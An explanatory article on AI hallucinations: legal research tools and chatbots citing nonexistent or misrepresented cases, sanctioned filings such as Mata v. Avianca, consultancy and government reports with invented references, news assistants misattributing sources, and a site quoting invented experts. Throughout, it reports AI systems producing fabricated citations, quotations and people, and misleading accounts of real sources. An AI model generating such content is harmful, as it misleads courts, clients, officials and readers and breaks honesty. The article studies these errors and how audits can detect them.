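Ask Practical Law AI was less reliable than Lexis+ AI, although the two had similar hallucination rates within the study's reported range of 17% to 33%. It gave incomplete answers to most questions, and about half of its full answers with citations were misleading. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search.

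Most of the published examples involve real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the state supreme court decision that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a court had recognised players' rights over what they made in the online world Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a case that another judge had decided. That answer was arguably consistent with the advertised promise because the case was real.

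Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and understand the source to notice the errors. They were harder to notice in the longer answers from Westlaw's tool, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The scoring seems fairly dependable, since a fourth person using only the written rules agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

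The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West &amp; Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. In a later test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, *VLAIR* (2025), three specialist tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 research questions. The four AI products finished within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). One of the specialist companies, Alexi, reports 80% accuracy for its tool and 71% for the lawyers. However, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing, so the results don't show how far Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

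### Chatbots and citation checkers

Many people draft legal documents with an ordinary chatbot. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The test ended with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show how current models behave.

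The same researchers planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs to see whether AI could find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

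Some false alarms came from treating a failure to find a citation in the records as evidence that it was invented. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, Free Law Project's database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A person who searches only one database can make the same mistake.

### A sanctioned filing: *Mata v. Avianca*

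Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarises the best-known case, an injury claim against the airline Avianca. When the airline asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their response cited at least six decisions that don't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations and references to further cases.

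When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and supplied what appeared to be copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they contained more bogus citations. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based his finding of bad faith on both the original filing and what the lawyers did after the first challenge.

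The lawyers had questioned the program that produced the claim again and treated its second answer as confirmation of the first. A search of any independent database of federal cases would have shown the problem.

When challenged, some later lawyers removed the evidence of fabrication but kept the claims it had supported. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, a lawyer in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that had rested on them, which the court called a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing didn't exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real, and the lawyer had to pay $2,500. Both changes made the text harder to check, because a reader can look up a quotation or a case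 name but not a bare statement of law.

### Who has to check, and who pays

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for verifying it, even if they used a reputable tool. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Vaquill quotes the appeals court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

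UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. The accuracy requirement matters most for subtle errors, because a lawyer can't meet it just by looking up the authority in a database.

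Judges have begun to expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half the cases cited in a lawyer's brief either didn't exist or were attributed to the wrong court. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, as UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts.

The penalties are often smaller than the disruption. Vaquill puts the median penalty in US cases involving lawyers at $3,000, though the *Couvrette* orders totalled $110,204. Opponents and court staff spend time looking for cases that don't exist. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge who also pointed to the harm to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. People without a lawyer are particularly vulnerable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point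 out that they are the most likely to rely on a chatbot and the least likely to have a subscription that would let them check it.

### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, has collected decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases that July. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

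An entry in Charlotin's database normally means that a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was punished, and most entries don't involve a lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Charlotin states that the database doesn't track fake citations more widely.

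The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. The latest figures will probably rise, because older decisions are added to the database as they are found. Even so, three quarters of decline weaken the claim by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that the problem was steadily growing and would not correct itself.

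A fall in recorded cases could also mean that more lawyers look up case names before filing. That would remove the easiest errors to catch without changing how often a filing misstates a real case.

### Consultancy and government reports

Consultants are paid partly for evidence that their clients can show to others. A government department may use a consultant's report to defend a policy in parliament, and the report's references let critics examine the basis for that policy.

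In 2025 Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed.

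That may reassure the client, but it doesn't explain what purpose the faulty references served in the report. They were unnecessary if the recommendations rested on interviews and the system's own records. If some findings did depend on them, deleting them left those findings unsupported. Taxpayers paid the part of the cost that Deloitte didn't refund, and officials had to deal with the corrections.

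In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a paper about the benefits of AI after the company GPTZero examined its 45 citations. Moon (2026) reports in *A report on the benefits of AI* that an investigation found the paper full of hallucinations. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, adds that GPTZero warns of a rise in such errors.

GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it benefits when a famous firm's report turns out to be faulty. Anyone can check its findings by looking for the 45 publications, so this interest matters more for the claim that a model produced the errors. A reference can also be wrong because someone copied it badly. The checker that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built found more than ten human typing errors in briefs from before 2022.

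Governments have also published invented references. In May 2026 Techdirt reported that South Africa had used AI to write a national AI policy, since withdrawn, and that the policy's citations were fake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. Citizens who responded to a draft policy in good faith have no remedy comparable to the refund a company can request.

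### News answers and invented experts

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC tested how well AI assistants tell news readers what happened, who said so, and whether a remark is fact or opinion. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

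They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. At least 11% of the answers therefore had a serious sourcing fault without a major inaccuracy. Those answers might have been true, but readers could not reliably confirm them.

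The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since assistants reuse their reporting and compete for their audience. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025. But the study began with a set of questions and judged every answer, so its percentages better indicate how often errors occur than a collection of embarrassing examples would.

In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, found that a site called News-USA Today was quoting EFF experts who don't exist. In a piece that Techdirt republished, Josh Richman of the EFF named five whom the site had quoted in the previous two months. After the EFF contacted the site, it ran a story quoting an invented EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen".

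Richman treats the quotations as a product of AI but allows that the site may have fabricated them some other way. The EFF could expose them quickly because it knows who works there, but ordinary readers couldn't. Opinions that nobody at the EFF had expressed put its reputation at risk. If the site had described a real employee as "privately worried" about a new law, even the EFF might have struggled to prove it wrong.

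### Which errors come to light

In all these cases, somebody checked a specific detail against a record and found it false. A judge searched for a decision, an academic recognised that a book didn't exist, or an employer read a list of its own supposed staff. Each check required a detail precise enough to test and a record to test it against.

Many additions cannot be reported as hallucinations because nobody can show that they are false. A legal brief might say that a company ended a contract "to avoid paying a bonus", although no document gives its reason. The other side may deny it, and the judge will probably treat the dispute as ordinary argument instead of an AI error. A consultant's report might say that output fell "because managers resisted the change", or that staff were "largely" satisfied. In either document, the writer may not know that the model added the motive, cause or qualification.

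The effect on public counts can be large. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a collection of documents contains 1,000 invented case names and 1,000 unsupported causes, and readers check a fifth of each.

| | Invented case names | Unsupported causes |
|---|---|---|
| In the documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Somebody checks | 200 | 200 |
| A record settles the matter | 200 | 10 |
| The statement turns out to be false | 200 | 5 |

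The public would hear of 40 invented cases for every unsupported cause, although the documents contain equal numbers of each. Different assumptions would change the ratio, but the public would still hear of more invented cases as long as checkers can use records to settle more checks of case names than of causes.

The public cases don't show that unsupported causes are common, because they would look much the same if such causes were rare. Similarly, the falling number of court cases is some evidence about fake citations but hardly any about invented reasons and motives.

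### Audits that don't wait for a scandal

Choosing documents without knowing whether anything is wrong with them gives a better estimate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes such an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large online collections. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were spread thinly across many papers, so waiting for complaints would have missed most of them, and checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction.

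The audit tests only whether a cited publication exists, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for. It also cannot show whether an author's explanation of a result came from the data or from a language model.

The legal evidence does not come from a representative sample of filings. Charlotin's database is drawn from decisions in which a court had already noticed a problem, and the Stanford researchers tested answers to their own questions rather than documents that lawyers had filed. A court could fill part of this gap by comparing each factual statement in a random sample of filings with the evidence in the case. A consultancy could do the same with its finished reports and the interview notes behind them.

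The auditor could ask the writer for the source of each statement that the records neither confirm nor contradict. Some would come from a phone call or a meeting that nobody had written up, and others only from the model's draft.
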